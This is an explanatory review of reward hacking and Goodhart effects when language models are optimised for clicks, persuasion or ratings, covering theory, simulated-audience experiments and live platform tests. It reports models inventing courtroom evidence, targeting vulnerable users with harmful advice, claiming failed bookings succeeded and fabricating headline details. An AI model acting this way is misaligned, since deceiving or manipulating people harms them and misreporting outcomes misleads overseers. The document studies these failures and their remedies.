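A proxy can also become worthless without doing visible damage. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

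### Objectives that leave something out

A metric can also do harm by ignoring something valuable that competes with what it counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that optimising such a metric eventually pushes total value below any level one cares to name, under these conditions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and the objective counts only some of them.
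- The attributes compete for limited resources, such as recipients' attention.
- Any change, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or bad on balance. Diminishing returns can ensure this, if each further unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less and less value, approaching zero.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.
- The system keeps going until the objective is as high as it can get.

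The result holds for any optimisation method and any choice of attributes, as long as the objective leaves at least one out. The third condition is also necessary, because without it a system could maximise some incomplete objective while total value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents the user's limited attention. The system counts only revenue and engagement quality. Say it starts with 2 of each, which leaves room for about 6.8 each of diversity and wellbeing, a total of 17.6. As the system shifts attention towards what it counts, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity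 and wellbeing reach zero. Over the same period, the sum of revenue and engagement quality rises steadily from 4 to 14.1.

The total stops falling there because I have assumed that no attribute can go below zero. The theorem's harsher conclusion requires an omitted attribute that can fall very low. For the operator of a single sales campaign, it probably can't fall that far, since most annoyed recipients can do little worse than block the sender and complain. The milder lesson, that value can rise for a while and then fall as the metric improves at the expense of everything else, applies more widely.

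### Readers who click on what they regret

Engagement can mislead even an operator who wants only to make users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such an operator to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The paper models each user as having an impulsive side ("system 1") and a considered side ("system 2"), and treats the considered side's preferences as what the user really wants.

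The user looks at a stream of items, such as posts or videos. After each one, the considered side still wants more with probability q. Separately, each item has a probability p of triggering the impulse to see another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness. When that happens the user carries on, even if the considered side has had enough. An item is worth v on average while the considered side is still interested and nothing afterwards, and each item takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. This gives

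mean session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

mean benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas the first term covers the time the user wanted to spend, and the second covers the time after that. Moreishness lengthens the session but reduces the benefit. With v = 3 and W = 1:

| Content | p | q | Mean session length | Mean benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
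| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

An operator who saw sessions grow from two items to five could not tell which change had happened. If the operator kept making content more moreish, sessions would grow to six items at p = 0.8, where the benefit is zero. Beyond that, the considered side would expect to lose by visiting, so the user would go "cold turkey" and stop coming just after session length had peaked.

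Even without moreishness, the most engaging content can be worth less per item and take longer to satisfy the user, like a series of instruction videos where one short video would have done. The model describes sessions on a platform and applies to outreach only by analogy, but a subject line that withholds the interesting detail seems to work on the same impulse.

### Drift while the model stands still

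A system can also drift after its operator has stopped changing it, because the people and programs that receive its messages adapt.

Recipients learn which messages to ignore. If they all learned at the same speed, the operator would notice the click rate falling, but busy people with money to spend may learn first. For example, a campaign might get 100 clicks a week, 30 from possible buyers. A year later, the possible buyers have mostly stopped clicking, while a bigger mailing list has brought in other people who click out of curiosity. The campaign still gets 100 clicks, but only 10 come from possible buyers, so the average click is worth a third of what it was.

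A well-tailored cover letter used to be a useful sign of a suitable applicant because it took effort to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) finds that after language models came into wide use, employers became much less willing to pay for workers who sent more customised proposals. Customisation also stopped predicting whether a hired worker would complete the job.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied a job platform that introduced its own AI writing tool. The association between tailoring a cover letter and getting a callback fell by 69.8% for letters written with the tool and by 35.8% for letters written without it. The second drop suggests that employers had begun to discount tailored letters in general, although some of those applicants may have used other AI tools. Recipients could likewise begin to discount personalised sales emails, even from a sender who still researches every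 prospect by hand.

Spam filters also adapt, because they learn from the messages that users report. A phrase that earned replies in spring may send an email to the spam folder by autumn, but a reward model trained in spring would still score it highly. Since emails in the spam folder count as delivered, the operator would see the reply rate fall without seeing why, and might conclude that the text needed more of the features that the reward model scores highly.

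All these messages draw on the same shared attention. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) treats it as a commons, a resource that one user can deplete for the others and that is hard to stop people from using. Economists expect people to overuse such resources, because each user gets the whole gain from taking more and bears only part of the loss.

Suppose a purchasing manager gets one sales email a week from each of 50 companies and reads 20 of those emails, chosen at random. Each company can expect 0.4 of its emails to be read per week. If one company starts sending two a week, its expected number nearly doubles, to 0.78, while every other company's falls to 0.39. An A/B test at that company would show a clear success. If all 50 do the same, each is back at 0.4 but sending twice as many emails. If the manager then loses patience and reads only 10, each company drops to 0.2, half its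 original number.

Anderson and de Palma, in *Competition for attention in the information (overload) age*, similarly find that advertising is excessive overall in a model where advertisers compete for limited attention. In their model of junk mail, spam and telemarketing, recipients decide how much to examine by the average benefit of what they get, so a sender of worthless messages also reduces the attention that useful ones receive. Making messages more expensive to send can improve their average quality, which leads recipients to examine more of them, and a further paper by Anderson and de Palma shows that a higher cost can leave every sender better off. Automated writing lowers that cost, so if the models are right, it could leave senders as a group worse off even though each gains from adopting it.

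### When a good proxy keeps raising value

Operators still have reason to use clicks. In the substance-and-bait example, choosing from ten drafts raises value from −0.50 to 0.16, and even with 100 drafts readers are better off than with no selection. Many real systems search no harder than that. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the same point in a far more extreme setting. It argues that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective tends towards catastrophe, but also proves that constraining the AI's capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes.

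Under some conditions, the goal keeps rising however hard a system optimises the metric. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that this happens when the goal and the metric's error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. The correlation between metric and goal among the top scores still shrinks towards zero, a pattern the paper calls benign Goodhart. If clicks no longer predict sales among an operator's most-clicked emails, the operator hasn't necessarily optimised too far, because those emails may still sell more than average as a group.

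A metric is also safer to optimise if it covers what currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in an incomplete objective raise total value if the objective counts the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resource, and if the system gives up other attributes only to improve those. This holds only for small improvements, because other attributes become more urgent as the counted ones grow, and someone has to revise the objective before that happens.

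Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, items might be worth between 2.9 and 3.1 and trigger the impulse for more at most 5% of the time. If the best sessions for the user average two items and bring a benefit of about 4, their theorem limits the loss from maximising engagement to about 0.56. A newsletter of routine product updates may come close to these conditions, but a feed that mixes news with gossip probably doesn't.

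An operator can also favour high-scoring drafts without always taking the top one, a method that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests as "soft" best-of-n. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, well-tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in true reward, starting at around 50 drafts. Tuning it requires some measure of true value, however, because the proxy score keeps rising past the best stopping point.

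These conditions concern one system and its own recipients, so they don't protect attention that many senders share. Each of the 50 companies writing to the purchasing manager made only one small change and had a test result to support it.

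## Experiments with models optimised for simulated audiences

The substance-and-bait example used invented numbers. Several research groups have run a similar process with real language models, using other language models to play buyers, voters, chatbot users or jurors. A simulated audience is cheap, and nobody is harmed if the writing model learns to lie to it. The researchers also know things that an operator often doesn't, such as whether a claim in a sales pitch is true. However, real people may not react the same way as a simulated audience.

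### More persuasive, and sometimes less accurate

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave language models three writing tasks: a sales pitch based on an Amazon description of an electronic product, a short campaign speech based on a candidate's biography, and a social media post based on a news article. They instructed the models to be compelling but faithful to the source. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for each task trained them on 1,024 sources and tested them on another 1,024.

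The audience was 20 personas, all simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They came from a dataset of character biographies, and the paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two versions of a text, wrote down its thoughts and chose the one it would buy, vote for or like.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on whichever of two versions most personas chose, together with the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Text feedback also trains the model to predict each persona's comments on the two versions. Unlike a vote on the whole text, a comment can identify which part of a pitch worked.

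The paper's summary pairs each gain with a cost:

- Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.
- Vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%.
- Engagement on social media rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

The gains are percentage points above an even split. In 56.3% of comparisons, simulated buyers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's, but they had to buy one of the two, so total sales could not rise. The harms are relative increases in rates that were mostly low to begin with. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method. In the sales task, the 6.3-point gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. In the election task,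 the gain in votes comes from Llama and both harms come from Qwen.

The absolute rates give a clearer picture:

| Share of texts flagged | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Invented numbers in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
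| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Invented numbers in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, and even those may be noise. GPT-4o judged the texts three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained Llama's pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's, so the whole difference comes from the first pass. The 188.6% rise, from about 17 Qwen posts with invented numbers to 49, is better supported because the three passes agreed closely.

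Two results don't fit the idea of a bargain. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly more successful, winning at most 50.5% of the time. Llama's posts became more popular while the share with invented numbers fell. After text feedback, both models invented numbers in roughly 5% of posts, although their initial rates were far apart. Perhaps the simulated readers preferred a certain amount of numerical detail and training moved both models towards it.

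The judge's definition of disinformation was also narrow, covering only numbers that were missing from the source. It catches a post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78, but misses a false claim with no number in it. For sales pitches, the judge applied a test based on US consumer protection law, and one trained model failed it by describing a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 18 of 20 texts for four of the five measures, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. However, ten clean pitches are too few to validate a rate of 2%, because a judge that wrongly flagged one clean pitch in 50 would roughly double the count but probably make no mistakes on ten.

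El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Averaged over models and methods, deceptive pitches rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%. Invented numbers in speeches didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The rise in populist language is therefore the most consistent finding, though how much it matters depends on whether one objects to phrases such as "fight for the people" in a speech.

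A courtroom game produced much larger effects. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, took 1,221 trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A language model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. After each round the juror stated a probability of guilt. The reward was

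final probability − starting probability

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, prosecutors based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both moved the stubborn juror by 0.86, to near certainty, up from 0.49 and 0.37 before training. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per game to more than six, although the prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present." In a trial held before 1914, one trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house and a handwritten note that wasn't on the evidence list. The smaller prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games after training on the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training on the stubborn juror, which was harder to persuade.

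Wei and colleagues then looked for the strategies that the reward favoured. They classified 8,800 games by which of 42 persuasion strategies the prosecutor had used, and adjusted for the case, the model and the prompt. Three dishonest or coercive strategies were among those most strongly associated with a higher final probability:

- misrepresentation, which distorts a real item of evidence
- false information, which adds an item that doesn't exist
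- belief coercion, which tells the juror what probability to hold

Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with higher probabilities. So the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of winning, and training drifted towards whatever worked and was easy to find. However, these are correlations, and a prosecutor may use several strategies in the same game.

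After training, the models also made more things up in conversations outside the courtroom, when they played an estate agent inviting a buyer to a viewing or a nutritionist giving advice.

### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is now an old model, though the mechanism doesn't depend on its age. In most settings, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The chatbot learned from both, then had new conversations with simulated users, and the cycle repeated.

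In one setting, users asked for help with problems such as gambling, drinking or anger. At first, all the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for endorsing what they wanted to do, and within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them to do it. Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic for every user to respond this way, since many people in that position want honest advice, so they made only some of the users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

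Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. A little arithmetic explains why a small minority is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains g in ratings from a vulnerable user and loses l with anyone else. If q is the probability that a particular user is vulnerable, the harmful reply pays when

q × g > (1 − q) × l

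Let q be the probability that a user rewards a harmful reply, g the gain if they do, and l the loss if they don't. A chatbot that can't tell users apart has to use q = 2% for everyone, so the harmful reply loses on average unless g is at least 49 times l. If a user's profile shows that they are likely to reward the reply, q is close to 1 for that person and the reply gains on average, however rare such users are.

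A chatbot can also learn to target vulnerable users from a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In another experiment, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for the vulnerable ones. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the word "gullible". When there were no profiles and the opening messages were identical, it distinguished the two groups less accurately, using the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

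These cues were unusually clear because the researchers gave each group its own kind of profile. Real customer records are messier. If 2% of recipients are vulnerable and g equals l, a cue has to be 49 times as common among them as among everyone else before the harmful reply's expected gain matches its expected loss. A job title probably isn't that informative, but a history of replying to every message might be, especially when combined with other data.

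Ordinary checks can miss this kind of targeting. If a chatbot harms only the vulnerable 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harm, and might dismiss one or two cases as flukes. Published benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were even less effective. The chatbot's scores on them were the same after training with 2% vulnerable users as before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the benchmark questions lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. If so, using more questions of the same kind would not help. Reviewing real conversations by type of user is more likely to reveal the harm, provided that someone thinks of the right breakdown.

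### Instructions, filters and penalties

El and Zou's writers and the courtroom prosecutors all had instructions to be truthful but became less truthful. Wei and colleagues tried more detailed instructions, which gave the prosecutor a full list of permitted and forbidden strategies. Before training, this cut the number of misaligned strategies (their term for the 11 dishonest or coercive ones) by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger. The effect wore off during training. The model still listed the prohibited strategies in its written reasoning but kept using them in its arguments.

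Williams and colleagues also tried safety training, mixing examples of safe behaviour into the chatbot's training until they made up as much as 75% of the data. The chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour almost as much as before, but it scored better on the benchmarks, so an operator relying on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Filtering the training data often reduced harm, but not reliably. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it considered harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see the error. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, whereas with the filter it tried to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination.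 The filter had removed the lies it could recognise, but replies that avoided admitting a failure still got better ratings.

Courtroom training made the prosecutor models worse at recognising their own fabrications, so some of the invented evidence may have been error rather than deliberate deceit. Wei and colleagues therefore trained them to tell real evidence from invented evidence. The models became almost perfectly accurate at this but still used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before.

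Changing the reward worked better. An auditing model checked each game for the 11 forbidden strategies, and the reward became

final probability − starting probability − 0.3 × (number of forbidden strategies used)

again with the formatting bonus. A forbidden strategy now paid only if it moved the juror by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 training steps, the number of such strategies had fallen by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger.

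The best combination was the list of permitted and forbidden strategies, the penalty, and brief training on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini before reinforcement learning. It reduced misaligned strategies by 72.1% and 60.5%. It also made the prosecutors more persuasive than the penalty and list alone did, improving the shift in the juror's belief by 31.0% and 48.5% instead of 27.3% and 26.0%. Training a model on honest arguments it had written itself gave little lasting benefit, perhaps because they taught it nothing new about persuading honestly.

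The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. This may be partly because it counts each strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor who has already invented one witness incurs no further penalty for inventing five more. Penalising each false claim would fix this, but training would then depend more heavily on the auditor's ability to count them. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts, but they checked only 30 games and saw its verdicts before giving their own.

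All these remedies require someone to define what counts as dishonest. The courtroom game supplies a complete list of true facts, so a program can find most made-up claims by checking them against the list. A company that sends sales emails would have to compile such a list for its own product, and it would have no equivalent for claims about the recipient's business or a competitor.

### Many publishers and one ranker

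Each experiment described so far trained one writer. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates many publishers adapting to the same audience, a language model that ranks web documents. Publishers have begun to edit their pages so that AI search tools will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In the simulation, documents that the model ranked higher were also more likely to be cited in its written answers. A randomly chosen cited document outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time.

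The simulation covered six kinds of content, with 20 search queries for each and five to ten documents per query. Every round had four steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query.
2. A simple statistical model compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as word count, number of paragraphs and density of citations, and picked the five that best separated them.
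3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. It had instructions to preserve facts.
4. At intervals, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

After 20 rounds, resembling a winner said less about a document's quality than it had at the start. The table shows the correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its judged quality, averaged over five runs. (The study didn't correlate quality with rank itself.)

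| Content | Correlation at start | After 20 rounds | Mean quality at start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

This looks like the causal form of Goodhart's law. Good documents may tend to have a certain length and layout, but copying these doesn't make a poor document good. The process noticeably lowered quality only for books and, to a lesser extent, web pages, but it made the winning profile less useful as a guide.

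It was a poor guide from the start, however. A correlation of 0.2 is weak, and for books the correlation began close to zero. The correlation also changed unevenly. For news, it was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the beginning, so a simulation that stopped there would have shown an improvement.

A control experiment supports the claim that copying winners caused the decline. When the rewriter aimed at randomly chosen features, the correlation rose by 0.001 for retail and 0.014 for debate and fell by 0.036 for news. In the main experiment, it fell by 0.047, 0.065 and 0.104 respectively. The comparison is least convincing for debate, because the control correlation started at 0.009 and had little room to fall towards zero.

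The ranker also rewarded different things in different types of content. In retail, success came to depend on structural features such as length and bold text. News rankings depended heavily on one or a few features, while in debate the ranker's preferences were unstable, which made them hard to copy. The documents hardly became more alike. Real publishers would see a noisier signal than the simulated ones did, and a search company could change its ranker in response, which the simulation doesn't allow.

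### How far simulated audiences resemble real ones

Text that language models write to attract engagement may differ from what people engage with. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit. They sorted the answers into four levels of engagement, comparing votes only among answers to the same question because a popular question brings votes to all its answers. For 900 of the questions, they then asked four language models to write an answer aimed at each level.

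One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored all the answers, including its own, for explicit reasoning, emotion and expression (framing, readability and memorable phrasing). The table shows how strongly each quality rose with engagement for subjective questions. The machine-written answers in the table are DeepSeek's.

| Quality | Correlation with votes, real answers | Correlation with target level, DeepSeek's answers |
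|---|---|---|
| Explicit reasoning | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Emotion | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Expression | 0.22 | 0.54 |

When asked for a more engaging answer, the model added more of everything, most of all reasoning. On the real sites, reasoning had a slight negative correlation with votes, while expression had a modest positive one. The correlation with emotion was so weak that a publisher would gain little by acting on it. Votes also depend on who wrote an answer, when they posted it and where the site displayed it, so these correlations don't show what would happen if an author changed the text.

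Zhang and colleagues trained a statistical model on the scores of machine-written answers to predict engagement. It ranked other machine-written answers almost perfectly, but it picked the most popular of four real answers only 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models that judged the real answers themselves also did badly, and the average correlations between their rankings and the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18.

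None of those judges was playing a persona, and a persona might do better. But adding personas may not help as much as their number suggests, because one model plays them all and they are likely to share its tastes. If the errors of any two personas have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error of 20 personas is

r + (1 − r) ÷ 20

times the variance for one persona. With r = 0.5, this is 0.525, so the 20 personas are about as informative as two independent people. However many personas the researcher added, they would never be worth more than two.

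El and Zou tested one result on real people by showing 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback. The trained model's pitch won 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Their significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but answers about the same product probably resemble each other. If the correlation among those answers were 0.2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 63%.

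Even so, El and Zou's survey is the best evidence that persuasion learned from a simulated audience can work on people. Its paid participants chose between two texts, and such choices may differ from behaviour on a live site. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, 100 students compared machine-written answers with real ones side by side. In 60.4% of pairs, most of them would rather endorse the machine's answer, even though votes on the sites hardly rewarded the heavy reasoning in such answers. El and Zou's survey also didn't test whether the deceptive pitches were the persuasive ones, or whether buyers would have bought from the seller again after discovering a false claim, such as that a watch case was silicone.

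A simulated failure is most likely to carry over when the real audience shares the weakness that produced it. People who ask a chatbot to book a flight can't see a failed attempt, so rewarding a system for immediate ratings could also teach it to hide the failure from real users. The courtroom result depends on a less realistic assumption. The juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", which left no reason to doubt the surveillance video. Readers of a sales email get no such assurance, though they may be unable to check a claim about a product's average savings, for example. Rewarding persuasion alone could well encourage false claims in real sales emails, but the figure of six per game can't be used to estimate how many.

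Comparisons between safeguards may generalise better than the rates themselves. When Wei and colleagues replaced the juror with a model from a different company, DeepSeek, the honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini again gave the best balance of honesty and persuasion. The penalty also reduced misaligned strategies in the house-viewing and nutrition conversations. Before launch, an operator could reasonably use a simulated audience to find out which failures a reward encourages and which safeguards suppress them. It would be a poor way to choose the subject line that will get customers to open an email, or to estimate how many customers the system will mislead.

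## Live tests of generated notifications, headlines and chat replies

Large platforms can test generated text on their own users, so they don't need a simulated audience. Random assignment shows whether the new text caused a change in the company's chosen metric, but not whether that metric was the right one to measure. Most published tests measure only clicks, time spent or repeat use.

### Notification clicks and daily users

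Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, sends notifications that invite people to open its app and watch a particular video. Its staff can write only a few thousand a day, so software writes many of them. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts notifications for each video in several styles, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. A reward model trained on small A/B tests then compares the drafts with the text from an older system. If a draft scores higher, it replaces the older text.

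In live tests, three measures rose by very different amounts:

| Measure | What it covers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CTR, replaced notifications | Machine-written notifications that got new text | +14.08% |
| CTR, public pool | Machine-written and human-written notifications together | +4.026% |
| Daily active users | Everyone who uses the app on a given day | +0.067% |

The two click rates differ mostly because one average includes the human-written notifications, which the new system left unchanged, and this dilutes the gain. If nothing else changed, the replaced notifications had been getting about 29% of the pool's clicks (4.026 ÷ 14.08).

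Daily active users include many more people whom the new text could not affect. Anyone who opens the app counts as active, so an extra click adds nobody to the total if that person would have opened Kuaishou anyway. The results for people who seldom used the app fit this explanation. Their click rate rose by only 2.6%, but the number active each day rose by 0.176%, more than twice the overall increase. Such small percentages can still matter to the company, since 0.067% of 100 million daily users is 67,000 people.

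The gap shows that a 14% rise in clicks doesn't imply a 14% rise in anything else Kuaishou wants. It doesn't prove that most of the extra clicks were worthless, because a regular user may click on a notification and enjoy the video without changing the daily total.

Clicks also don't convert into daily users at a fixed rate. Kuaishou's previous system for writing notifications had raised CTR by 4.330% and daily users by 0.052%, a slightly larger gain in clicks and a slightly smaller gain in users than the newer one. Bie and colleagues give no margins of error, so this difference may be noise. Choosing better videos may raise daily users more than describing them better. *HGenPush* (2026) reports on a Kuaishou system that selects which videos to promote. The system's first version raised CTR by only 0.998% but daily users by 0.126%. That CTR covers all notifications, so the click figures aren't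 strictly comparable.

None of these numbers measure whether people were glad they had clicked. Kuaishou has data that would help. Bie and colleagues trained their writer only on notifications where fewer than 40% of views were short, more than 50% were long, and fewer than 1% of users gave strongly negative feedback, but they don't report these rates for the live test. They also warn that poor notifications lead people to turn notifications off or delete the app, but don't report how many people did so. There is better evidence for the video-selection system, where adding a component to a version that had considered only clicks raised the share of videos watched to the end by 0.90%.

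Bie and colleagues also tried training the writing model directly on the reward model's scores, using reinforcement learning and related methods, but did not deploy the result. Naming a celebrity or giving a specific number often raises clicks considerably, and training can reinforce these tactics until the model adds names and numbers unrelated to the video. The team considered this unacceptable.

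A celebrity's name can be the information a fan needs, but this reward model compares only the texts of two notifications, not the video, so it can't distinguish a real appearance from an invented one. Best-of-n uses the same reward model, but its drafts come from a model that hasn't been trained to maximize the reward score. The paper doesn't report how often the models trained by reinforcement learning fabricated details.

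### Headlines and reading time

GESE, a system from the Chinese internet company Baidu, writes several headlines for each article or video and chooses among them for each reader. Chen and colleagues trained the headline generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined the predicted click rate, a penalty for inaccurate or unsafe headlines, and bonuses for novelty and variety. They also trained a version without the accuracy penalty to measure how the headlines would change.

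| Version of the headline writer | Predicted CTR score | Factual consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates headlines with high click rates | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| Reinforcement learning with the full reward | 11.38 | 80.17 |
| The same, without the accuracy penalty | 12.79 | 47.32 |

A language model assigns the consistency score by judging whether the source supports the headline, so the score isn't the percentage of headlines that are true. Its fall from 80 to 47 is still very large, and it came with a 12% rise in the predicted click score. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking and describe the results as clickbait or invention.

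No reader saw the headlines from the version without the penalty, so their real click rate might have been lower than the reward model predicted. In the table, moving from imitation to the full reward improved both accuracy and predicted clicks. The two conflicted only in the version without the penalty.

In a live test, the full system raised CTR by 2.57%, impressions by 0.79% and dwell time (the time users spend reading or watching) by 0.87%, compared with the original headlines. Chen and colleagues conclude that the headlines are not clickbait and that the system serves "genuine user utility".

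This conclusion depends partly on what dwell time means, which the paper doesn't define. If it is the total for each user, the increase is less reassuring, because clicks rose by about 3.4% (1.0257 × 1.0079 = 1.034) and the average time per click would have fallen by about 2.4%. Readers who felt misled could explain that fall, but so could a fair headline that attracted people with only a mild interest in the subject, who may leave sooner.

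If dwell time is instead an average for each article opened, the 0.87% is better evidence that readers found what they expected. Reading time is still a crude measure, though. Baidu could learn more from the share of readers who leave within a few seconds, and even more by asking a sample of readers whether the article matched its headline.

The averages may also hide differences between groups of readers. Baidu chooses headlines using data such as a person's age, education and estimated spending level. Chen and colleagues give the example of a group that prefers headlines designed to arouse curiosity over informative ones. They infer this preference from clicks, so people in such a group will get more of these headlines whether or not they are glad they clicked. The system adapts to groups in a similar way to the simulated chatbot that learned to give harmful advice to vulnerable users,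 though the stakes are far lower.

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* that clickbait is an avoidable result of optimising for engagement. In their view, it exaggerates techniques that are legitimate in moderation, such as asking a question or holding back a detail. Their system steers a language model as it writes each word, using one guide model to encourage chosen techniques and another to discourage wording that resembles clickbait.

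The clickbait detector was almost perfect on test data, but the test was easy because GPT-4o-mini had written the clickbait on request and the ordinary headlines came from the news agency Reuters. The evidence for the rewriting is a table of five headlines with their rewritten versions, not all of which are convincing. One original headline was about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million contract from the Pentagon. The system kept the sum when the clickbait control was off, but when it was on, the system removed the sum and added "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?"

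Aperstein and colleagues leave tests with readers and real clicks to future work. Baidu's live test is better evidence for their claim, because clicks rose even though the writing model was trained with a penalty for inaccuracy. Such a penalty can't rule out every kind of clickbait, because a headline can be accurate and still withhold the article's main point.

### Meta's chat characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters. Meta released the last eight after the public launch in July 2024 and gave each a seven-day A/B test. The tests measured:

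- engagement breadth, which is the average share of the test period's time units (such as days) in which a user engaged with the characters
- engagement depth, which is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all

Seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, which hardly changed breadth in the live test (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%. Before each release, Meta uses a reward model to compare the new version's replies with the old version's, and a win rate of 50% means no predicted difference. Version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on traffic from real users but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from people testing the system for Meta.

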